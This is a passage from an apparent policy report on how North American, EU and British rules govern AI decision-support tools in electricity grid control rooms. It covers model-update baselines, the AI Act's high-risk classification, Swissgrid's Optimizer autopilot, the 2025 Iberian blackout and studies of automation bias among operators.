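The rules on information are further along in allowing for cloud use. CIP-011 and CIP-004 protect information that could help someone break into a control system, such as a network diagram with addresses. CIP-004 used to contain provisions that unintentionally kept this information out of the cloud, but a version in force since January 2024 replaced them. *Grid Transformation* (Mejia) identifies the parts of the two standards that apply when a utility stores such information in the cloud.

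A TSO using a cloud-based text assistant therefore has to control what staff type or upload, even if the assistant is out of scope. An engineer who pastes in a firewall configuration and asks for an explanation has sent protected information to the provider. The grid model that an attacker would need for a false data injection may fall outside the definition of protected information, since it describes power lines rather than computers, but the TSO should still protect it.

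### A model update that leaves the baseline unchanged

Under the versions of CIP-010 that TSOs have worked with so far, a system's baseline consists of its operating system, installed programs and their versions, open network ports and security patches. Before changing any of these, the TSO must authorise the change and identify which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, the TSO must verify that those controls still work and update the baseline record.

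This works well for a conventional program, whose behaviour depends mostly on its code and settings. A learned model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are usually stored in a separate file. Suppose a supplier replaces that file, and the adviser now recommends a cut of 10 MW instead of 20 MW for the two lines carrying 120 MW. The program's version, ports and patches stay the same. A TSO that treats the parameter file as data therefore does not have to authorise the replacement, even though its operators are now getting dangerous advice.

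Behaviour can change in other ways too:

- A tool that retrains every month on archived measurements replaces its own parameters.
- A text assistant gives new answers when someone edits its standing instructions or the procedures it searches.
- A cloud provider may replace a language model while keeping the same product name.

Even when the supplier issues a new program version, the required checks deal with security. The TSO would confirm that the firewall still blocks what it should and that the file came from the real supplier, but it would not have to test how the adviser responds to an overloaded line.

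The new version of CIP-010 lets TSOs manage changes by methods other than a fixed baseline. In its order, FERC explains this flexibility by pointing to how virtual machines move between servers, and doesn't specifically discuss learned models. A TSO could use the flexibility to track model changes properly, or it could define a change so narrowly that a new parameter file still doesn't count.

The remedy is technically simple. The TSO can calculate a hash of the parameter file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and record it in the baseline along with the instructions and the version of the document store. The contract can forbid updates without notice. Before accepting an update, engineers can run the old and new models on the same cases. If the recommendations differ in 40 of 1,000 cases, they can study those 40 in detail. They also need cases with known correct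 answers, because the comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

If a supplier ships a security fix and a new model in one package, the TSO has 35 days to install it or justify a delay, which may be too short to test the model. In that case, the TSO must either give operators an untested model or leave a known security flaw unpatched. Suppliers should therefore deliver security fixes and new models separately, and a TSO can require this when it buys the tool.

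### AI in the 2026 roadmap

NERC's board asked staff for a roadmap testing the CIP standards against new risks, and the terms of reference mentioned AI. The published roadmap recommends wider use of multi-factor authentication, protection for communications over public networks and faster work on the cloud rules. It makes no recommendation specifically on AI tools.

One reason may be NERC's July 2025 survey. In the ranking of 21 risks that Buchanan presents, attacks on AI tools came 18th, while supply-chain attacks came first and the compromise of cloud systems eighth. This is weak evidence that the risk is small. NERC received only 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks, and the scores were close together. The survey also predates the flaw discoveries of 2026. Because it covered attacks, it provides little evidence about the risk of an AI tool that gives wrong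 advice because the grid has changed since the tool was trained.

The roadmap gives a good reason for working on basic security first. An increasing share of the equipment that operates the grid is rated low-impact or unrated, so the stricter rules do not cover it. An AI tool in a well-protected control centre depends on readings from that equipment. Better passwords and patching at a wind farm could protect the tool more than a new rule about the tool itself.

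### Voluntary guidance

Guidance on the quality of AI advice is voluntary. In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC recommends that the operator make the final decision and that tools warn when their inputs are unlike anything in their training data. NERC also asks whether staff could run the grid if the tool suddenly failed.

That question is hard to answer because staffing changes after a tool arrives. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, lists among the expected benefits of AI that less experienced operators could do the work of senior ones. That would help a TSO that cannot find enough skilled staff. But if the TSO then fills its night shift with less experienced operators, the answer to the white paper's question may be no. A TSO should answer it for the people on the actual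 rota, and again whenever the rota changes.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led a group of agencies from several countries in publishing principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Under these principles, operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and plans for failure. The principles apply to factories and waterworks as well as grids, so they are too general to specify how many test cases a TSO's adviser has to pass.

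EPRI's SAFERai.power could supply some of that detail. It grew out of EPRI's Open Power AI consortium, and its planned risk framework will sort uses of AI into tiers, as T&D World reports. Tiers would usefully supplement the 15-minute test, which gives only a yes or no. A day-ahead planning tool could then get moderate testing instead of none.

The initiative's risk templates should help with model updates, because the supplier knows what it changed and the utility knows how its operators use the tool. Microsoft and NVIDIA are founding members, so companies that sell AI will help write the criteria for judging it. These companies have technical knowledge that utilities lack, but utilities and NERC should make sure the toolkit includes tests that a commercial product can fail.

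### Should AI requirements be binding?

The case for binding requirements starts with a gap in the CIP standards, which protect the computer an AI tool runs on but leave the question of whether its advice is right to voluntary guidance. A TSO saves money by skipping the voluntary tests, but neighbouring grids share the consequences if its operators follow bad advice. The rule on alarm monitors took 13 years after the 2003 blackout, and the next rule could take as long if regulators wait for an accident involving AI.

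The main argument against binding rules is that nobody yet knows what to require. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the robustness of a grid adviser, and a standard based on a poor measure would be slow to change. The cloud project has run for about three years without producing a standard. Binding rules also take time to comply with, even when they only permit something new. FERC estimates that about 400 organisations will each spend 577 hours over three years updating documents for the virtualisation rule. NERC warns in its roadmap against adding requirements indiscriminately. A TSO that finds an adviser too burdensome may leave its operators with older tools that are no safer.

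A rule for "AI" would also have to define the term. A broad definition would cover the search in GridOptions, which does not learn, while suppliers would be tempted to escape a narrow one by renaming their products. The European Union nevertheless regulates AI as such through its AI Act.

The objections are strongest against a required level of accuracy and much weaker against two small extensions of existing duties. NERC could require TSOs to treat any change that can alter a real-time adviser's recommendations as a change to the adviser's baseline, and to test the recommendations before the change goes live. It could also extend the rule on alarm monitors to every tool that operators rely on in real time. Both requirements would also apply to conventional software, so neither would need a definition of AI, and engineers already know how to meet them.

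## European rules and the question of what counts as a safety component

Most of the engineering requirements in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Few of the Act's requirements apply to a grid decision-support tool outside that class. Whether a tool is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a "safety component". The EU redefined that term in July 2026, and the European Commission has so far explained it only in draft.

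### When a grid tool is high-risk

Software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the definition, under which an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A neural network that proposes switching actions clearly qualifies. GridOptions is a harder case because it searches and calculates without learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, includes search and optimisation in a list of AI technologies, which suggests that such a tool can count. But earlier Commission guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation and simple heuristics, so TenneT could argue that the Act does not cover GridOptions. It could not make that argument for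 a planner with a learned component.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, among other infrastructure. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

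The Omnibus adds that a system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

*Recital 55*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, defines safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Read literally, this would exclude an AI program that replaced the state estimator, because the control room could not work without it. That can hardly be the intention, and such a program should still count as a safety component because its failure would be dangerous. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it.

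### Classifying a day-ahead switching adviser

Suppose a TSO uses an AI planner such as GridOptions to propose substation switching for the next day. The case for calling it high-risk starts with its purpose, which is to keep every line within its limits and satisfy the N-1 criterion. An overloaded line can endanger people or cut off a town, so a faulty plan can cause the harm the planner is meant to prevent. The grid can also run without the planner, which fits the recital.

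However, a TSO can buy such a planner mainly to save money. Operators could often get the same security without it by paying producers to change their output, which makes the planner look more like an optimisation tool than a safety component. A bad plan would also overload equipment only if both the AC power-flow calculation and the operator's own check in the EMS failed to catch it. Eurelectric (2025), the association of Europe's electricity industry, asked the Commission to limit the class to AI that directly affects safety components and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms".

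The argument about money is weaker than the argument about distance from harm, because a planner that also has to satisfy the N-1 criterion is not used *solely* for optimisation. The Commission relies on reasoning similar to the second argument in its draft examples for electricity. The table shows five of these examples, taken from *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act.

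| Tool | Draft class | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk | None given |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk | It only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several and does not act |
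| Forecasts demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk | It has no direct link to the potential harm |

The first two tools are nearly the same, yet they fall into different classes. The Commission is also inconsistent about tools that the infrastructure can do without. It classes a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges as high-risk, although it notes that the bridges can be managed without the detector. But it excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it.

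None of the examples is a switching adviser. The outage warning comes closest, since an operator might respond to it by switching. The Commission reasons that a false warning does not cause an outage, which is true but leaves out missed warnings. If a control room relies on an AI warning tool as FirstEnergy relied on its alarms in 2003, the tool's failure can endanger people even though it does not operate any equipment.

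Under the current draft, a day-ahead planning tool is probably not high-risk if operators retest each plan before switching. The case for treating a tool as high-risk is much stronger if operators consult it after an unexpected outage, when they have minutes to act. The Act has no fixed time limit like the North American 15-minute test, but an error leads more directly to harm when operators have less time to catch it.

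A tool that only advises operators may still be high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard interprets the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, although the Commission's remark that the outage warning tool does not act by itself suggests that it does. The Act supports the law firm's reading. Its article on human oversight, which applies only to high-risk systems, specifically mentions over-reliance on systems that provide recommendations. That mention would make little sense if human approval always took a system out of the high-risk class.

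The provider, usually the tool's supplier, states the tool's intended purpose, and advertising counts as part of that statement. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier that promotes a decision-support tool as protection against blackouts cannot avoid the high-risk classification merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

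### The exemption for tools with little influence

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also either perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect deviations from past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

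A switching planner fits the exemption for preparatory work poorly, although a supplier might claim it on the grounds that the operator decides afterwards. TenneT's operators choose from the strategies on the dashboard, so the tool largely determines which options they consider. A text assistant that only finds the current version of a procedure fits the exemption better. The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to have limited relevance for critical infrastructure, because the failure of a system that directly protects a grid is rarely harmless.

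A provider that uses the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system. A provider that concludes that its tool is not a safety component appears to have neither duty, because the tool then never enters the list. This gives providers a reason to argue about the definition instead of using the exemption. A TSO can correct for this by asking for the written reasoning in either case when it buys a tool.

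### What the duties mean in engineering terms

The table lists the main requirements for a high-risk system, with evidence that the provider of a switching adviser could produce for each. The last column is an interpretation, because the Act covers uses as different as grids and recruitment and contains no grid-specific tests.

| Article | Requirement | Evidence for a switching adviser |
|---|---|---|
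| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | A list of failures, with a test and an acceptable rate for each |
| 10 | Use suitable data for training and testing | Test cases with insecure hours, missing readings and wrong line statuses |
| 12 | Record events automatically | The inputs, their age, the model version and the recommendation |
| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Trials in which operators have to reject bad advice |
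| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Results under faults and attacks, as well as on ordinary days |

Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider chooses beforehand. If the threshold is one harmful recommendation in 1,000, then by the rule of three, the provider needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an operator using yesterday's day-ahead plan in real time because a line has just tripped.

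If a line trips at 15:12, investigators need to know what the tool recommended at 15:08 and which data it used. Providers and TSOs must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a tool whose errors may depend on the season. A fault that appears only on cold January evenings could recur a year later, after the TSO has deleted the first record.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system safely. For a decision-support tool, stopping safely includes clearing old recommendations from the screen. The people overseeing the system must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak if a provider can meet it with a training slide, because an operator who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong recommendation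 on a night shift.

Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. A second copy of the same model does not guarantee this resilience, because a common-cause failure could disable both copies.

The article also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they enter service. Suppose operators follow a planner's advice to split one substation every sunny day. After a year, the planner's archive contains hundreds of sunny days with the substation split and none with it unsplit. Retraining only on measured results then provides no new evidence on whether leaving it unsplit has become better. The provider can reduce this problem by simulating the alternatives and adding the results to the training data.

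The provider must take suitable measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components (such as a downloaded language model) and inputs designed to cause a mistake. False data injection is harder to place on this list, because a model that draws the right conclusion from false readings has made no mistake. A provider that tests only the model can therefore pass even if false readings still lead the tool to give the operator dangerous advice.

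The Omnibus links this duty to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This mainly helps commercial suppliers, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products placed on the market.

### The supplier's duties and the TSO's

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* explains. A TSO that buys a finished decision-support tool is normally a deployer, or user. The provider must design, test and document the system, while the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff with the authority to overrule the tool, monitor it and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

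The deployer is also responsible for the input data it controls. This matters on a grid because the TSO supplies the measurements and the network model. If the network model still shows a line in service an hour after it tripped, the supplier can fairly say that its adviser worked as specified. The contract should therefore state which data errors the adviser must detect and how it must respond to them.

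A TSO that builds a decision-support tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes using it oneself. If GridOptions were high-risk, TenneT would be in this position and would also assess its own compliance. The European Union notes that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Such a TSO should therefore have people outside the development team do the assessment, since no external assessor will look for what the developers missed.

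Picault and Goubet, at RTE, read the Act as requiring human oversight in critical infrastructure, and they designed their study assistant to meet that requirement. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and an assistant for engineers' studies is probably not one. Their caution is still useful, because a tool's risk class can change when people use it for a new purpose.

A TSO can also become a provider without intending to, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a TSO might buy a general text assistant and later instruct operators to ask it how long an overloaded line may stay in service. If that use is high-risk, the TSO takes over the provider's duties. The original supplier then has to give the TSO technical documentation, information about known failure modes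 and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A TSO needs to check for such a clause before it changes the use.

National authorities will supervise these tools. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office exclusive power over many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but critical infrastructure is an exception (copy of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

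### Dates and missing standards

The duties for high-risk grid tools apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus that delayed it entered into force only six days before. The European Union's stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Those standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covers quality management. The Commission also plans guidelines on how to comply. But the 2027 date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After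 The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension.

General standards will still leave gaps for grids. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that the Act and the EU's voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI need to be made more specific for critical systems. A standard might require a provider to measure robustness without specifying which line outages to simulate. Measures like AI4REALNET's could fill part of that gap.

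Tools already in service by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that installs one tool in November 2027 can sell identical ones in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining a machine-learning tool for each customer's grid, which changes its parameters but not its program, is a change of design.

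The exemption could also discourage useful updates. A grid changes every month, so an advisory tool will slowly become less accurate if its supplier stops updating it to keep the exemption. Moving a day-ahead planner into real-time use should count as a significant change, because it alters both the purpose and the computing method. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state-owned TSO such as TenneT would need legal advice on whether it is a public authority.

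### Grid rules on the loss of tools

European TSOs must also follow operating rules that apply whatever software they use. The main one is the System Operation Guideline, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, which is binding despite its name. Article 24 requires each TSO to ensure that its critical tools are available, reliable and redundant. These include grid monitoring facilities (including the state estimator), the means of controlling switches, links to other control rooms, and tools for operational security analysis (including contingency analysis). Each TSO must have a business continuity plan for the loss of these tools and review it every year.

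Under Article 18, a grid is in the emergency state if a failure makes such tools unavailable for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is within its limits. In the two-line example, the TSO could be carrying a secure 100 MW and still have to declare an emergency because it can no longer check that the transfer is secure. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the TSO noticing the failure. FirstEnergy's alarms stopped at 14:14 in 2003, so under a similar rule the emergency would have begun at 14:44, 58 minutes before its operators recognised the fault.

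Article 24 does not mention AI advisers, so its effect depends on what the adviser replaces. If a TSO keeps its conventional contingency analysis running and adds an adviser beside it, losing the adviser for an hour does not trigger the emergency state. If the TSO replaces the contingency analysis with a fast neural network, the network becomes a tool for operational security analysis. The TSO must then provide redundancy for it, and losing it for 30 minutes triggers the emergency state. A TSO can apply this distinction without deciding whether the software is AI. However, the 30-minute rule covers only unavailable tools, so it does not apply to an adviser that is running but giving wrong answers.

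A companion law, the network code on emergency and restoration (Regulation (EU) 2017/2196), requires each TSO to have at least one backup control room in a separate location, with the critical tools and at least 24 hours of backup power. The TSO must be able to move operations there within three hours and must test the transfer every year. An AI decision-support tool has to be in the backup room only if it is a critical tool. If it is not there, the yearly test is a good opportunity to find out whether operators can manage without it.

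### Cybersecurity duties for the whole TSO

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers TSOs as part of the energy sector. It requires them to manage risks to all the networks and information systems they use, so an adviser is covered even if it is not high-risk under the AI Act. The required measures include access control, backups, incident handling, staff training and checks on suppliers. For an adviser, the supplier checks should cover whoever trained the model and whoever can update it. Managers must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, the TSO must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Each country implements NIS2 through its own law, so the details vary.

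The network code on cybersecurity, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, adds duties for organisations whose compromise could disturb electricity flows between countries. It sorts them by the potential impact of an attack and requires stricter controls where the impact is critical. The EU is phasing in these duties, partly because ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, first had to help develop the methods for assessing risk. The code also sets a shorter reporting deadline than NIS2. An affected organisation has to share information on an attack within four hours of learning that it is reportable. If an attacker quietly altered an adviser's training data, the four hours would not begin until somebody noticed.

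Neither law sets a standard for judging whether the advice is right. If a planner is not classed as high-risk, a European TSO can therefore choose how thoroughly to test the planner's recommendations, much as a North American operator can.

### Ofgem's guidance in Great Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In May 2025 Ofgem, its energy regulator, published non-statutory guidance on the ethical use of AI, covering good practice in governance, risk and staff skills. The guidance creates no new obligations, but existing licences, safety law and cybersecurity rules still apply when a company uses AI. Ofgem expects companies to match their precautions to the risk of each use, so NESO, the system operator, would not have to decide whether a switching adviser is a safety component before choosing how to test it. Ofgem can also revise its guidance faster than the EU can amend a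 law. But if a company skipped the recommended tests, Ofgem could act only if it found a breach of some other duty. A British supplier that sells a high-risk adviser in the EU must comply with the Act there, and NESO could ask for the same evidence when it buys the product.

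## Swissgrid's Optimizer and the limits of human approval

NERC advises TSOs to leave the final decision to the human operator, and the EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Swissgrid, the Swiss TSO, has dropped the approval step for activating control energy (balancing reserve), which its Optimizer now does while operators supervise. The Optimizer is therefore a good case for testing the common claim that human approval makes an AI tool safe.

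### What the Optimizer decides

If clouds cut solar output 100 MW below the forecast, Swissgrid has to find 100 MW elsewhere. It buys this power from suppliers who have offered to change their output or consumption at short notice. A conventional controller continuously adjusts the automatic part of this reserve in response to the measured imbalance. Operators used to order the manual part themselves, based on the imbalance they expected. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company uses the manual reserve first and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations.

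The Optimizer now forecasts the imbalance, selects which kind of control energy to use and activates the cheapest offers. Swissgrid argues for automating this because operators have all the data they need but rarely have time to analyse it.

The Optimizer began as an advisory tool, and operators hardly used it. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that they doubted a machine could do better than people with decades of experience, and that using it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help raise usage. It then turned the tool into an autopilot, which went into production between January and May 2025.

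Swissgrid's experience suggests that the approval step can take so much time that operators ignore the advisory tool, which then can do little harm but also does no good. The project's stated goal was to raise the usage rate as far as possible, but a high usage rate is not evidence that the recommendations were right.

### Bounds, intervention and fallback

Swissgrid has published little about the Optimizer's safeguards. Operators regularly check and categorise its results, but Swissgrid appears not to have explained whether they can veto a single activation, how they switch the tool off, how much power it may activate at once, or what it does when its input data stops. There also appear to be no public figures on how often the tool is wrong. The obvious fallback is for operators to order the manual reserve themselves again, but Swissgrid has not described a procedure or drill for this.

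The Optimizer's task partly limits the harm its mistakes can do. It can activate only what suppliers have offered, and the automatic reserve should correct many of its errors. Suppose the grid is short by 100 MW, but the Optimizer forecasts a shortage of 180 MW and activates 180 MW. The grid then has 80 MW too much, and the controller lowers the automatic reserve by 80 MW. Swissgrid has wasted money and has less reserve for the next surprise, but the grid stays in balance because the controller responds to the measured imbalance, not to the Optimizer's forecast.

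A wrong switching action has no such automatic correction and can overload a line within minutes. Swissgrid's decision to drop human approval for control energy is therefore weak evidence that a TSO could safely do the same for switching.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by high voltage. It affected more than 50 million people. A 49-member expert panel published ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* in March 2026. The times below come from that report, a briefing on it, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

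| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power flows and voltages oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation involves much of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages in Spain start to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
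| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Too much reactive power caused the voltage to rise. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, while generators and shunt reactors (large coils that operators can connect to the grid) absorb it. When the voltage gets too high, a power station's protection disconnects the station from the grid. The station then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next station disconnects.

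The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada trip. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an assistant that recommends actions in less than three seconds and leaves the decision to the operator. If such a tool had responded to the Granada trip, its advice would have appeared at about 12:33:00, and the operator would have had 16 seconds to read, judge and carry it out before the next loss of generation.

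Carrying out the action takes part of that time. Suppose a reactor is connected 20 seconds after the operator decides to use it. For the reactor to have an effect by 12:33:16, the operator has to decide by 12:32:56, a second before the first trip. A faster AI model would not help, because the person and the switching take up most of the time.

Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped, but according to ENTSO-E, about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of them only minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. The panel recommends automatic control of these reactors. This does not require AI, because a simple controller could connect a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a set value for a few seconds.

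An advisory tool could have been more useful earlier. Operators had stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They then had about ten minutes before the fast rise began. In that time, a tool could have shown how little capacity to absorb reactive power was left, and an operator could have approved its advice. The operator would have needed some trust in the tool, because voltages had settled below 420 kV and the grid looked normal. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, although some power stations had to stay connected only up to that level.

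Human approval is practical while operators prepare the grid for trouble, but not during a collapse as fast as Spain's. In 2003, by contrast, an hour passed between FirstEnergy's first line loss and the start of the cascade, which gave operators enough time to act on good advice. The Optimizer would have made no difference in Spain because it balances generation against consumption and does not control voltage.

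### How often people catch wrong advice

Even with enough time, an operator may accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias. No public study appears to have given wrong recommendations to enough grid operators to measure how often they reject them. TenneT's user study of GridOptions, for example, included no poor solutions.

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, came closest to the right setting. They used PNNL's replica of a control room to test a neural network that recommends remedial actions. The participant solved seven scenarios, once with the tool and once without. The researchers recorded the time taken, the number and size of the actions, the remaining limit violations, heart-rate variability as a sign of mental workload, and answers to a questionnaire on trust.

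The experiment had only one pilot participant, so it cannot show how operators in general respond to bad advice. But the method would work well for testing this if researchers recruited more operators and added wrong recommendations, such as one to start a generator that is out of service.

Medicine has better data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

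| Radiologists | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, although the radiologists believed they did. A 30% error rate is also far higher than a TSO would accept. Operators who see errors less often might be less alert, but they also have measurements and simulations to check the advice against.

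A second medical experiment found a much smaller effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

The effect may have been smaller because participants had already given their own answer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but a TSO could easily try asking operators for their own answer first. When planning the next day, for example, operators could write down their switching plan before they open the tool's suggestions. There may be no time for this after an unexpected outage.

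A supervisor who doesn't approve each action can also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the grid is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. An operator who orders control energy all day has to follow the imbalance closely. One who checks the Optimizer's results from time to time may learn of a problem only when the reserve is nearly used up, and then needs several minutes to understand it. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite research by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that automation errors had the worst consequences at the highest levels of automation. That finding is not specific to grids, and Swissgrid has not published measurements of its operators' situation awareness.

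### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows how the quality of the tool and the attention of the operator combine:

errors acted on = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 1% are wrong. If operators catch 90% of the 100 errors, they act on 10. The supplier then improves the tool so that only 0.2% are wrong. If operators now trust it more and catch only half of the 20 errors, they still act on 10. If they catch only 20%, they act on 16, which is more than before even though the tool makes a fifth as many errors.

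The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but the operator cannot see some of them. In the example with 100 errors, suppose 30 come from false measurements that also appear on the operator's own screens. The operator catches none of these and 90% of the other 70, and so acts on 37 errors instead of 10. Closer attention would hardly help, and the TSO would need a second source of data to catch those 30.

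Operators also reject good advice. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, they lose 198 useful actions while stopping 90 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each error can do. Rejecting an offer of cheap control energy costs a little money, whereas approving a bad switching action could black out a town.

For a system that acts without approval, *d* is zero at the moment of action. If the Optimizer made one decision every 15 minutes, it would make about 35,000 a year, and a 1% error rate would mean about 350 wrong activations. That error rate could be acceptable if each wrong activation is small and the automatic reserve corrects it, but not for actions that nobody can reverse in time.

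*d* has to be measured in a test, and small tests give very uncertain estimates. If operators catch nine of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If they catch 90 of 100, it runs from about 82% to 95%. A TSO with few operators would need to spread the 100 errors over many months, because operators who see several in one session will start looking for them. These tests should be run in a simulator because a missed error there does no harm.

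### Lost skills

Automation also takes away the practice that operators need to work without it. Suppose 30 operators take turns at one desk staffed around the clock. If they order control energy by hand, each gets about 290 hours of practice a year. If an autopilot does the work 99.9% of the time, the remaining nine hours a year give each operator less than 20 minutes. A more reliable tool therefore leaves operators less prepared for its failure, unless the TSO arranges other practice.

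This risk is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it from grid control rooms. Swissgrid's autopilot has been in production only since 2025, and many of its operators learned the job without it. The effect might become visible only when operators who have never worked without the autopilot take over.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a related problem in an experiment with lay people. Participants who had received biased recommendations did not make fewer errors once they worked without the AI, and they also applied its bias to ambiguous cases. They seem to have learned a general rule from the AI's mistakes.

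If operators pick up the tool's errors, the manual fallback can repeat them. Suppose the tool always orders too much power on windy evenings. After watching it for a year, operators may think that amount is normal and order it themselves when they take over. Drills without the tool should therefore compare operators' decisions with the correct answer, because comparing them with the tool's decisions would hide the shared error.

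### RAND's simulations

Dependence can also grow across the grid as more companies adopt similar software. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this at RAND, a US research organisation, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. Their "operators" are power producers and companies that buy power for consumers, not control-room staff. Each tries to increase its own payoff, and all lose if generation and consumption do not match.

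In each round the model picks one player, who chooses a new level of generation or consumption. Players with AI can choose from every possible level, while the others can choose only levels close to their present one. The probability of choosing an option *a* is

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*a*′))

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff from that option, the sum covers all available options, and *T* controls how strongly the player prefers the best one.

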